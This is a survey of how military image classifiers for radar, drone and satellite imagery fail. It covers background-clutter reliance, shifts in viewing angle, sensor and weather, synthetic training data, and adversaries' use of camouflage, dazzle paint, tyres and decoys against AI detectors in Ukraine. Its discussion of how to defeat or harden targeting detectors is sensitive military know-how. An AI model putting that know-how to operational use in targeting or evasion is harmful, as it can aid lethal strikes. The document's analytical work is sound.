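To measure what a network trained on whole images actually uses, Li and colleagues calculated Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the team consists of three regions (target, shadow and clutter), and the winnings are the network's raw score for the correct class. The value of region i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

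The sum runs over every set S of the other regions, including the empty set. Here |S| is the number of regions in S, n is the total number of regions, and v(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible and faint noise fills the rest. The formula averages how much a region adds to the score over every order in which the regions could appear. With three regions, the first factor is 1/3 when S contains zero or two regions and 1/6 when it contains one.

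Suppose adding clutter raises the score from 0 to 3 when nothing else is visible, from 3 to 9 when the target is visible, from 0 to 3 when the shadow is visible, and from 6 to 12 when both are. The clutter's Shapley value is then 3/3 + 6/6 + 3/6 + 6/3 = 4.5, or 37.5% of the full score of 12. Removing the clutter from the whole image would have suggested a contribution of 6, because this method credits the clutter with all of the score that depends on clutter and target together.

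Clutter's share on MSTAR ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks. Four of them show the spread (the rest of the credit went to the shadow):

| Network | Clutter | Target | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 50% | 27% | 98.2% |

Clutter contributed a larger share of the score in the most accurate of the eight networks than in any other, so choosing a network by its MSTAR accuracy could mean choosing one that relies more on the background. In A-ConvNet, the target's contribution was negative for the four classes with the lowest signal-to-clutter ratios, so showing the vehicle lowered the score for the correct answer. The exact shares depend on the noise used as filler and on outlines derived from 3D models, which don't always match the real images.

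Li and colleagues also found that each class had a characteristic SCR, nearly the same in the training and test sets, so the networks could use the relative brightness of the ground to help identify the vehicle. To remove this cue, they multiplied the clutter brightness in each image by 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20), where SCR′ is a new ratio drawn at random between 11 and 14 dB. For example, raising an image's SCR from 8 to 12 dB dims its clutter to 63% of its original brightness. Clutter then contributed less to the networks' classifications, but the larger networks still relied on it, apparently because dimming the ground leaves its texture intact.

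### The tank classifier that learned the weather

These measurements resemble a story that people in AI have told for decades. In the usual version, researchers train a neural network for the US Army to detect tanks hidden in photographs of woods. The network passes its tests but fails on new pictures. Someone then notices that all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

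*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the tank story, found no primary source for it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Stuart Dreyfus printed the story in 1992 and called it a legend. In their version, the tanks appear on the sunny day. Hubert Dreyfus also included the story in his own book that year, but did not call it a legend there. In other versions, the error comes from the time of day or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed, and the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood.

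The essay finds some real events that may lie behind the story. In 1964 Kanal and Randall published work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that the work succeeded well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and he mentioned no failure. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that he had attended a talk about a tank-detecting network some fifty years earlier, and had suggested there that the network was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't say that anyone had confirmed this. The essay proposes that his suggestion came to be told as fact as people repeated the story, which is plausible but unproven.

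In radar images, the brightness of the background can act as a cue to a vehicle's class. *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that in widely used JPEG copies of MSTAR images, the ground around the BRDM-2 armoured car was much brighter than the ground around the 2S1 howitzer at an elevation angle of 30 degrees. A network trained on such copies reached 97.2% accuracy, but this fell to 65.3% when it was tested on versions with balanced contrast. A network trained on balanced images reached 88.5%. Balancing also changes the vehicle's appearance, so the fall in accuracy may overstate the effect of background brightness.

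*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that a modern network would be unlikely to fail as in the story, partly because most networks are pretrained on large and varied collections of photographs. The radar evidence supports this only in part. Li and colleagues report that pretraining raised ConvNeXtTiny's test accuracy from 55% to 98% and reduced its reliance on clutter, but clutter still received half the credit. However, networks trained on MSTAR usually learn something about both the vehicle and the ground, unlike the network in the story, which learned nothing about tanks.

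### Reducing reliance on the background

The simplest remedy is to crop the image around the vehicle, which requires knowing the vehicle's size and position. Li and colleagues found that cropping to a quarter of the original area still left enough nearby clutter to interfere. A mask that follows the vehicle's outline removes more of the clutter, but a network may then learn from the mask's sharp edge. Shaya's target-only images relied on boxes that people had drawn. A system in use would first have to find the vehicle, and an error in locating it could cut off part of the vehicle.

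Findings differ on whether hiding the background lowers scores in familiar scenes. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) found that two networks became less accurate on MSTAR as the images included more of the ground around each vehicle. But Shaya's network scored slightly higher with the whole image. Removing a misleading cue may therefore leave scores unchanged, or even lower them, in a test where the cue still works.

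Other methods leave the image whole and change what the network learns from it. Dong and colleagues add a module that learns to give more weight to the vehicle's features and less to the background's. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) pairs each training image with a copy whose clutter is blank or random noise, and trains the network to produce similar internal features for both. HDANet, a network proposed by Li, Yang and colleagues, learns a soft mask and applies it to its internal features. The mask needs guidance during training because an ordinary attention module, meant to emphasise useful regions, gave the clutter more weight than the vehicle. Training therefore also requires HDANet to mark where the vehicle is, and penalises it for letting too much of the image through. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level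 Feature Fusion* (2025) aims to separate vehicle from clutter without training on correct masks.

Among ordinary networks, HDANet has the best published result on ATRNet-STAR's change-of-scene test, 33.6%. ConvNeXt scored 16.5% in the same comparison by Liu and colleagues, though it beat HDANet in the ordinary test, 96.0% to 89.1%. HDANet and the benchmark come from the same university. Training details also matter a good deal, since Shaya's ConvNeXt reached 22.8% on the change-of-scene test. Hiding the background raised that to 30.8%, close to HDANet's score.

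Swapping backgrounds is a more direct test of whether a network relies on them. Geng and colleagues cut out MSTAR vehicles with their shadows and placed them on other ground from the same radar campaign, including roads, streams, parking lots and areas with trees or small buildings. They used separate sets of backgrounds for training and testing. Networks trained on the original images did noticeably worse on the swapped ones, with accuracy of 50% to 60% according to Shaya. Training with varied backgrounds made networks robust to the change.

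However, a pasted vehicle keeps the echo it had on open grass. Real trees would block part of that echo and add their own, so a network trained on pasted images may learn to ignore the trees without learning what a vehicle looks like among them. Even HDANet correctly identified only 27.6% of the vehicles in ATRNet-STAR's woodland.

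## Changes of viewing angle, sensor and weather

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. It can come from a change of background, viewing angle, sensor or weather. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) distinguishes shifts that alter the look of familiar objects from shifts that bring in new ones. Fog that dims a T-72 changes the image but not the correct label, which is called covariate shift. When an army fields a vehicle absent from the training images, the set of correct labels changes too. A classifier with 40 classes divides its probability among those 40, so it cannot label a forty-first correctly. At best, the detector scores the new vehicle below the threshold and misses it.

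A change in viewing angle, sensor or weather can also cause an error before the classifier runs. Deshmukh and colleagues write a detector's output as P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | b, x) P(b | x) db, where x is the image, b the candidate boxes and y the final boxes and classes. If fog leaves 40 of 100 vehicles without a candidate box, recall cannot exceed 60%, however well engineers retrain the classifier.

### The same vehicle from another angle or sensor

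A camera directly above a lorry records its roof, while a camera at a low angle records mostly its side, including the wheels and windows. For a box-shaped vehicle that is as tall as it is wide and seen side-on, the roof makes up sin θ / (sin θ + cos θ) of the vehicle's area in the image, where θ is the depression angle. The roof's share is 21% at 15 degrees, 63% at 60 degrees and 100% at 90 degrees. A network that distinguishes lorries by their sides therefore has little information to use in overhead images.

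Some views are harder for detectors even when they are familiar. In *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise*, detectors did consistently better with the drone's camera pointing straight down than at 30 degrees, where objects hide one another more. They generally did worse as the drone climbed from 30 to 100 metres. On one benchmark, *CrossVL* (2026) found that mAP was lower for aerial views than for ground views, by 9.3 points for one version of its detector and 12.6 points for another. Both benchmarks include the harder views as well as the easier ones, so these gaps probably reflect small or hidden objects more than unfamiliar angles.

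The radar benchmark ATRNet-STAR separates the effects of several changes. Liu and colleagues trained ten networks under some conditions and tested them under others:

| Change between training and test | Training images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 68,091 | 96.4% |
| Radar band (wavelength of about 3.1 cm to 2.1 cm) | 27,711 | 89.2% |
| Polarisation | 24,361 | 84.6% |
| Depression angle (15° to 30°, 45° and 60°) | 24,361 | 43.1% |
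| Direction (one sixth of the circle to the rest) | 18,636 | 29.0% |

The polarisation and depression-angle tests used training sets of the same size, so the amount of data does not explain the difference between 84.6% and 43.1%. A new angle changes which surfaces reflect the beam back, while a new band or polarisation does not change the geometry. In the test of direction, networks trained on views from 0 to 60 degrees did best on views from 300 to 360 degrees. This may be because those views are mirror images of the training views, if the angles are measured from the vehicle's nose.

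Changing the thermal camera can reduce accuracy much more than changing the radar band did. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested detectors that look for small drones in thermal video. Detectors trained on greyscale images scored an mAP below 0.095 out of 1 on a set that shows temperature in false colour. Detectors trained on the false-colour set did considerably better on greyscale images. The sets also differ in scenes and camera positions, so colour may not be the main cause. Even with a single camera, a detector could abruptly lose a drone when automatic gain control changed the contrast partway through a video.

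### Shaya's test with a fixed number of images

Collecting images from more angles usually also increases the number of images. Shaya separated the two effects by training each network on 230 images of every vehicle type in ATRNet-STAR, regardless of how many angles they came from. Shaya trained networks on each of the 14 combinations of the four depression angles that omitted at least one, then tested them on the omitted angles. This design isolates the effect of angle, whereas several conditions changed at once in the Air Force's missile-recognition test.

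Mean accuracy was about 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% on held-out images from that angle.

Training on more angles did not raise accuracy. With a 15-degree gap between training and test angles, mean accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Networks trained only at 30 degrees identified 71.0% of vehicles seen at 45 degrees. Replacing half their training images with views at 60 degrees, so that the training angles lay on both sides of the test angle, gave 71.3%. Replacing half with views at 15 degrees lowered accuracy to 63.9%, since fewer images came from the most useful angle.

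The results for single training angles show how much the averages conceal:

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | – | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | – | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | – |

Recognition suffered far more when the depression angle changed from 45 to 60 degrees than when it changed from 45 to 30. Shaya suggests, without testing it, that shadow length, layover and the brightest reflecting parts change fastest at steep angles. Shadow length does not fit, because a vehicle's shadow shrinks by 42% both from 30 to 45 degrees and from 45 to 60. Layover, which shifts the top of a vehicle towards the radar by the vehicle's height times the tangent of the depression angle, fits better. For a vehicle 3 m high, the shift is 1.7 m at 30 degrees, 3 m at 45 and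 5.2 m at 60.

The training and test images came from the same scenes, so a system would probably do worse than these figures when both the viewing angle and the place are new.

### Vehicles missing from part of the library

Radar recognition systems rely on libraries of reference images, which usually cover some vehicles from more angles than others. Shaya simulated this by training networks on 15-degree views of all 40 vehicle types and 60-degree views of only 30. Accuracy on 60-degree images of the other ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had training images at 60 degrees. Each of the 40 types took a turn among the ten left out, so both figures cover the same vehicles.

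The networks labeled 89.5% of the images of missing vehicles as one of the 30 vehicles they had seen at 60 degrees, compared with the 75% expected from uniform guessing. Apparently the networks had learned to associate the steep view itself with those 30 types. The effect was smaller when the angles were closer. Accuracy on the missing types fell from 41.0% to 28.7% at a 30-degree gap, and from 71.0% to 68.6% at a 15-degree gap.

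A routine test could miss this problem. The networks identified 68.6% of the 30 covered types at 60 degrees, and a tester without images of the other ten at that angle would see only that figure. Shaya calls the resulting errors confident, but the experiment counted the names the networks chose and did not report their confidence scores.

### Cloud, haze, snow and darkness

Most weather tests add simulated weather to clear images, so that only the weather differs. Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *REOBench*, applied 12 kinds of corruption at five strengths to DIOR, a set of overhead photographs. Detectors built on eight pretrained networks each lost an average of 5.5 to 8.5 mAP points. One of the stronger detectors scored 70.2 on clean images. Its score fell by about 3.5 points under either cloud or haze, 7.5 under motion blur, and 12.8 when the scale changed, as it does when an aircraft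 flies higher or lower.

Averaging a detector's results over mild and severe versions of a condition can hide a complete failure. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors that search drone photographs for missing people. They simulated nine conditions, including smoke, dust, rain and low light, each at three strengths. They chose each detector's threshold on clear images and kept it fixed, as an operator in the field would have to. On one of the two datasets, the detectors lost at most 11% of their recall in rain. When the simulation left 4.5% of the light, about the level of a dim dusk, recall fell to zero for every detector on both datasets. On 300 real night photographs, the detectors found 2 of 759 people.

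mAP, which covers a range of thresholds, also collapsed, so the fixed threshold does not explain the failure. Contrast alone does not predict how badly a detector will do either. Heavy smoke and heavy dust reduced contrast to nearly the same level, but one detector's recall was 0.391 in smoke and 0.058 in dust.

Bad weather mostly causes misses, which are hard for an analyst to notice. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) simulated scenes of small drones, each in both clear and bad weather. Snow lowered mAP by 8.1 points and raised the miss rate by 15.8 points, while fog lowered mAP by 6.2 points and raised the miss rate by 12.7. The share of detections that were false hardly changed. Snow also made the boxes around detected drones less exact, since the mAP loss grew to 12.2 points under stricter matching. In the *AegisBench* tests, the boxes around detected people mostly stayed on target, so the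 effect on box position may depend on the target or the kind of weather.

Simulated weather may leave out something important. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) uses clouds copied from real satellite images to make its simulation more realistic. For *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)*, Mokayed (2023) instead filmed vehicles from drones in real snow, including fresh snow in bright sun and patchy snow in poor light. Real footage includes what a simulation omits, but the scene changes along with the weather, so the cause of an error is harder to isolate.

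Bad weather also harms detection in thermal images. *WiSE-OD* (2025) added simulated corruptions to infrared images. In one set of results, average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was at most 11.3% under snow but reached 35.8% under random noise.

Training on images of bad weather generally works better than cleaning up an image before detection, according to research that *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) reviews. But the training images must resemble the real conditions. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on images with milder darkness. This recovered 0.06 to 0.19 of recall at the darkest simulated level, but the improvement did not carry over to the real night photographs.

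### Synthetic training images

Synthetic images could fill gaps in a training set without more flights, but they introduce their own shift because a detector trained on them must work on real photographs. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, reports that varying the lighting, textures, backgrounds and poses often helps more than making the images look real. Wide variation makes it more likely that real conditions fall within the range the detector has seen.

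Besides renderings of 3D models, Fokkinga and colleagues tested pictures from an image generator. They adapted the generator to each vehicle type using the same 8 or 24 photographs that trained the detector, and generated 150 pictures per type. With 8 photographs per type, adding the generated pictures raised the detector's mAP50 from 62.9 to 70.9.

The generator tended to draw vehicles from the front or slightly to one side, even when the written instructions specified another view. Fokkinga and colleagues corrected this by also giving it outlines taken from 3D models, which raised the score with 8 photographs per vehicle type to 76.0. Adding the renderings as well raised the score to 82.7, close to the 83.1 achieved with 24 photographs per type and no synthetic images.

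With 24 photographs, the outlines made no clear difference. The test photographs probably showed vehicles from the same frontal angles that the generator tends to produce, so the test could not measure whether varied angles help a detector recognise a vehicle from above.

### General image-and-language models

General image-and-language models answer written questions about pictures and are trained on far more subjects than any military dataset covers. *OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 general and specialised models on 9,275 overhead images. The general models did well at broad tasks such as naming the type of land, where GPT-4o scored 89.3%. But GPT-4o correctly located only 16.6% of the objects that the questions described, even though each image in that test had a single prominent object. *GeoSolver* (2026) likewise found that the mean overlap (IoU) between commercial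 models' boxes and the correct ones was typically below 15%. In *TDBench* (2025), which placed simulated cameras 5 to 150 metres above the same scenes, accuracy generally fell with height.

Larger models were not consistently better. *OmniEarth* includes two sizes of each of two open models, with sizes given in billions of weights:

| Task (score in %) | Qwen3-VL, 8 | Qwen3-VL, 32 | InternVL3.5, 8 | InternVL3.5, 38 |
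|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a single prominent object | 64.8 | 56.1 | 53.1 | 69.8 |
| Locate a described object among several | 56.1 | 41.0 | 18.9 | 13.8 |
| Name the specific type of object | 52.5 | 50.1 | 36.6 | 48.3 |
| Answer questions about degraded images | 42.9 | 45.1 | 42.1 | 46.6 |

The larger versions did slightly better on degraded images, but GeoRSCLIP, a specialised model trained to match overhead images with text, had the highest score on that task, at 57.8%. These figures don't measure how much the degradation lowered accuracy, because the task has no matching questions about clean versions of the images. Fu and colleagues also found that many specialised models did almost as well when they received the questions without the images, so these models must have relied heavily on the wording.

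The commercial models in these comparisons are much less capable than those of December 2026, so their scores are poor evidence of what current models can do. The scores show only that general training alone did not produce reliable detection in overhead images.

Larger networks make conventional detectors more accurate, but they don't reduce the proportion of accuracy lost when images are corrupted. *REOBench* describes larger networks as more sensitive to corruption in detection because they lose more mAP points. In one pair, however, the larger network fell from 70.2 to 64.0 and the smaller from 60.4 to 54.9. Each lost about 9% of its score, and the larger network remained well ahead.

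### What more data can and cannot cover

More data helps when it covers the condition that will change. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a ConvNeXt network scored 96.0% when its training images included all four depression angles. When they included only 15-degree views, it scored 43.1% on the other three angles. The first test also had more training images and a random split that favours high scores, but these differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

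More training images taken under the same conditions help less. Liu and colleagues and Shaya both trained a ConvNeXt on images taken at 15 degrees, but Liu and colleagues had about 609 images per vehicle and Shaya had 230. The larger set gave higher accuracy at 30 degrees (63.2% against 54.6%) and 45 degrees (45.1% against 41.0%), but made no useful difference at 60 degrees (21.3% against 22.4%). The two studies trained their networks differently, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that extra images help mainly near the angles at which they were taken.

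An armed force can plan for angles, seasons, times of day and known sensors, but the number of combinations makes this difficult. Four depression angles, 12 directions, five kinds of scene, two radar bands and four polarisations make 1,920 combinations for each vehicle, before any change of weather. The ATRNet-STAR dataset took nearly two years to build, including six months of collection by eight people, but it covers most scenes only from directions 30 degrees apart.

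Training data cannot include a vehicle that nobody yet knows about, or every modification that crews will make in the field. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that wider training data is not guaranteed to cover the conditions of use, because developers cannot anticipate all of them. More data also cannot recover evidence that the sensor did not record. If a night photograph contains no usable trace of a person, another sensor is needed to detect them.

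Gaps in depression angle are easy to recognise because a radar operator knows the angle of every image. Shaya proposes that software compare this angle with the nearest one in the library for each candidate vehicle and pass the image to an analyst when the difference is large. This check works only for vehicles already in the library.

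## Camouflage and decoys

Concealment, such as a net over a tank, is meant to cause a miss, while a decoy, such as an inflatable tank in an empty field, is meant to cause a false alarm. A disguise can also lead a detector to find an object but misclassify it, as when a crew builds a canvas frame around a tank to make it look like a lorry and the detector reports "lorry". For an analyst searching only for tanks, this has the same effect as a miss.

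### Fooling people, machines or both

A net or a tree line blocks the camera's view of a vehicle, so people and programs both have less evidence to work with. Other methods leave the vehicle in plain view and change only the features a program relies on. Schwegmann (2022), in *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition*, points out that the features that make an object stand out to a person don't carry over to AI, because a network's features depend on its training images and are hard to discover. Schwegmann proposes using tools that estimate which parts of an image influenced the network's answer, and designing camouflage to alter those parts. Human observers would also have to test the result, since a pattern that defeats a network may be obvious to a soldier.

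Camouflage that fools people may still help a neural network recognise the object it covers. Manufacturers print camouflage nets from a template, so the pattern repeats. In Saab's *Why camouflage designers can’t ignore AI*, Schwegmann warns that AI learns recurring features and that very uniform camouflage tends to make classification easier. Saab sells camouflage, and the article gives no measurements, but the argument is consistent with how networks learn. Antipov (2026), in *Невидим для человека и для ИИ*, reports on Chinese camouflage modelled on the octopus that is supposed to fool both people and AI.

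People can also use evidence outside the vehicle's outline. In Life.ru's *Танк в кустах*, the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin gives the example of a tank that drives into a line of trees. A network trained to recognise armoured vehicles may find nothing, while an experienced operator notices the tracks on the ground and works out where the tank went.

Whether a method of deception also fools people affects who can correct a detector's error. If a net matches the bushes around it, showing the same image to an analyst may not help. A paint pattern that fools only the detector would not fool an analyst who glanced at the vehicle, but an analyst who checks only the boxes the detector draws will not look at a vehicle without one.

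### Is "tank" the wrong label for an inflatable tank?

Suppose a detector labels an inflatable tank "tank" with a score of 0.93 because the decoy has the right size, colour and outline. This is a false alarm, but a person labelling the same photograph for the test set would probably also write "tank", and the evaluator would then count the detection as correct. The evaluator can catch the error only if the labels come from someone who knows what the object was.

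When a detector labels an inflatable decoy "tank", the label can mean that the object looks like the tanks in the training images, or that it is a tank. Detectors are trained to match labels to appearances, and this one is right about how the decoy looks. The mistake is to infer from its appearance that it is a real tank, which an analyst does by trusting the label, or a designer does by building a weapon that acts on it. This inference is usually safe because most things that look like tanks are tanks, but an opponent can change that by adding decoys. If a field holds 20 tanks and 5 perfect decoys, and the detector reports them all, 80% of its reports are of real tanks. With 60 decoys, the share falls to 25%, although each object looks the same as before.

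Mistaking a decoy for a tank is excusable in a detector only if nothing in the image exposes the decoy. Many decoys have visible flaws, such as a sagging barrel or a missing shadow. A detector that misses such a flaw has made an error that more training could correct. Saab expects poorly designed decoys to lose value for this reason, while decoys that reproduce the specific features AI systems rely on could gain value. If the image shows no flaw, no amount of training on similar images will help, and the force needs other evidence, such as engine heat or a radar image, before it treats the object as a tank.

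### Zebra-striped lorries in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of strangely painted Russian Ural and KamAZ lorries began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres.

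Ukraine had been stepping up drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front. According to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which relays a report by *The Telegraph*, strikes at these middle distances quadrupled between February and May, and the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. The drones used included the US-made Hornet, which is built of polystyrene. According to RFE/RL, an operator reportedly selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the Hornet then flies into it without further steering.

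Paint might stop the software from flagging the lorry during the search, or make it lose the lorry during the final approach. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) mentioned the Hornet's AI guidance in the final phase. Newdick thinks the paint is more likely meant to disrupt the search. This is more plausible because once an operator has selected a lorry, the drone only has to follow it, and bold stripes might even make that easier.

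Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector will perform worse on striped lorries if its training images did not include them. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, likewise said that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution". The painters are deliberately making the lorries look different from those in the training images. A network trained on dark green lorries may have learned to rely on colour as well as shape. White stripes cover much of that colour, which could push the detection score below the threshold.

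Journalists call the pattern "dazzle" after the paint that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. Wilkinson wanted German submarine crews to misjudge a ship's course, speed and distance. Defense Express, a Ukrainian publication cited in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, points out that AI recognition doesn't depend on those measurements. Any success at sea would therefore be little evidence of whether stripes work on a detector.

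### How long would the paint work?

Humphreys expected any particular pattern to work only briefly. Developers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, the Russians could then change the paint, and the cycle would repeat. *The Economist*, as reported by LA.LV's *Zebras” pret mākslīgo intelektu*, also expected the advantage to disappear once striped lorries became common enough to enter the training data.

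The Ukrainians might not need thousands of photographs, because in experiments by Fokkinga and colleagues, renderings of 3D models improved a detector that had only 24 real photographs of each vehicle. Developers could train the network to rely more on shape by putting random paint patterns on a 3D model of a KamAZ, including patterns nobody has used yet. Newdick also mentions training in a digital environment, but says it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of new patterns.

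A network that accepts lorries in any paint may also accept more civilian lorries. De Cubber said that a system trained to find military buses should not extend the category to school buses. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, said in Modern Ghana that a system trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Newdick, however, says the stripes could help a drone hunt Russian lorries because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Both could be right, since stripes may be a reliable sign of a Russian lorry on an empty military road but a poor one on roads that soldiers share with civilians.

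### Human operators and thermal cameras

A person can easily recognise a lorry under the stripes, which also make it much more conspicuous than ordinary green paint. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every drone strike. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory, noted in July that remote human operators still flew the battlefield drones.

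Human authorisation guards against wrong strikes better than against missed targets. An operator who watches the video throughout the flight can spot a striped lorry that the software has overlooked, but one who supervises several drones and waits for the software to flag something may never see the lorry.

Some drones also choose their own targets, so no operator is there to notice the classifier's mistakes. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that a Russian Molniya drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, killing three people, had chosen its target itself, according to analysis of the wreckage. The same article describes the Bumblebee drones of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, which can operate with or without a pilot.

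Paint also does little to hide an engine's heat. Marijan argued that stripes would offer very little protection if a drone relied mainly on a thermal camera, and Defense Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, said an operator using one might not even notice them. Newdick wrote that infrared sensors may be unaffected, especially at longer wavelengths. At shorter infrared wavelengths, cameras record mostly reflected light, so a pattern can still show. In the same Modern Ghana report, Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said the outcome would also depend on how the drone combines its cameras and whether the Russians add thermal camouflage.

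### Did the stripes work?

There is no public evidence that the striped paint protected lorries from drones. None of the published accounts describes a drone that ignored a lorry because of its paint or compares the losses of striped and plain lorries. Newdick wrote on 1 June that the effect was not yet known. One of the Russian bloggers quoted by Modern Ghana thought the paint unlikely to affect modern algorithms, but added that only use in combat would show whether it did. Brave1 wrote in a post reproduced in Darik News' *Русия използва камуфлаж от Първата световна война срещу украинските дронове* that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia. Brave1 gave RFE/RL no details, and it has an obvious interest in appearing unworried.

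RFE/RL suggested that the swirling pattern might mean the Russians were already changing their paint in response. But Newdick's article had shown both patterns a few days earlier, so they may just be the work of different painters.

A fair comparison would need the number of journeys by striped and plain lorries on the same roads, and the number of strikes on each. Suppose 10% of the lorries had stripes. Striped lorries would then suffer about 13 of every 130 strikes if the paint did nothing, and about 7 if it halved their risk. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so even a careful count over one month might not show whether the paint worked.

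The British Admiralty's figures for 1918 show how hard such data are to interpret. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) gives them as follows:

| | Dazzle-painted ships | Unpainted ships |
|---|---|---|
| Sailings on which a ship was attacked | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Ships sunk, as a share of those hit | 43% | 54% |
| Ships struck amidships, as a share of those hit | 41% | 52% |

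Submarines attacked painted ships more often, but the painted ships they hit were less likely to sink. If torpedoes hit both groups equally often per attack, these differences nearly cancel out, since 1.47 × 0.43 is about 0.63 for the painted ships and 1.12 × 0.54 is about 0.60 for the others. The painted ships may also have differed in size, speed or route, which could affect the results.

Fast Company finds clearer evidence in American data, in which submarines sank 78 unpainted merchant ships and only 18 painted ones between March and November 1918. But it doesn't say how many ships of each kind were at sea, so the totals can't show whether the paint helped. The paint was also meant to mislead people looking through periscopes, so neither set of figures measures how stripes affect a detector.

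### Tyres on bombers

From about August 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers with old tyres laid across their wings and fuselages, including a Tu-95MS at the Engels-2 air base. The publication *The War Zone* suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian cruise missiles and drones that compare their camera view with a stored picture of the target.

In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, cited the tyres in a discussion of AI models and their data. Moore said that with tyres on top of the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick treats Moore's remark as confirming the tyres' purpose.

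Moore's remark is good evidence that tyres can mislead some recognition software, since Central Command uses such software. But Moore gave no error rates and did not say any missile had missed a bomber because of the tyres. The tyres may also affect a weapon that matches what it sees to a stored picture differently than they affect a trained detector. The weapon's operators could replace the picture with a recent satellite image of the aircraft with tyres on it, whereas a detector would need retraining.

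According to Newdick, Moore also said that programmers could spend enormous amounts of time on computer vision and gain very little once a new pattern appeared. Laying tyres on a wing or painting a lorry takes little equipment, so the side using camouflage can usually change it again cheaply.

Russia has also painted aircraft and submarines on the ground at its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete, according to RFE/RL. Unlike the tyres, which are used for concealment, these paintings are decoys, and a missing shadow can expose them.

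### How much ordinary camouflage hides

Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer who has repeatedly had to decide how much AI to put in semi-autonomous weapons, says that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are all still camouflaged. Livingstone (2026) interviewed Matviyuk for the *Military Times* article *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cited here from the copy carried by Air Force Times.

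This estimate comes from someone with practical experience, but the published passage gives no count or test to support it. It also gives no figure for vehicles in the open, so readers can't work out how much of the loss camouflage causes. If the same software detected 90% of uncovered vehicles and 45% of camouflaged ones, camouflage would halve its detection rate. If it detected only 55% of uncovered vehicles, most of its failures on camouflaged ones would have other causes, such as distance, poor light or weak software.

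Some trials of detectors leave out this comparison because, as described earlier, their evaluators don't count a miss when the target was under a net. Taylor and colleagues' combined detector found 133 cars, apparently all among those classed as visible, so it missed all 22 others. Those 22 were hidden by accident rather than by military nets, but the result suggests that a detector's average score can mask complete failure on well-covered objects.

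A better trial would photograph the same vehicles from the same positions with and without a net. It would also include empty nets, because a detector that has learned to recognise nets will find covered vehicles but may also report a vehicle under an empty net, so an army could use spare nets as decoys. The trial should vary the net's pattern to test Schwegmann's warning about repetition. Schwegmann also told Saab that AI systems struggle with heavily concealed, partly hidden and low-contrast objects, which agrees with Matviyuk's account but adds no measurement.

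### What decoys cost each side

In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) judges a decoy by whether the opponent spends more attacking it than the deceiver spent on it, and whether it gives the deceiver more freedom to act. Maurin fought in Ukraine and has a commercial interest in decoys, having founded a company that develops them.

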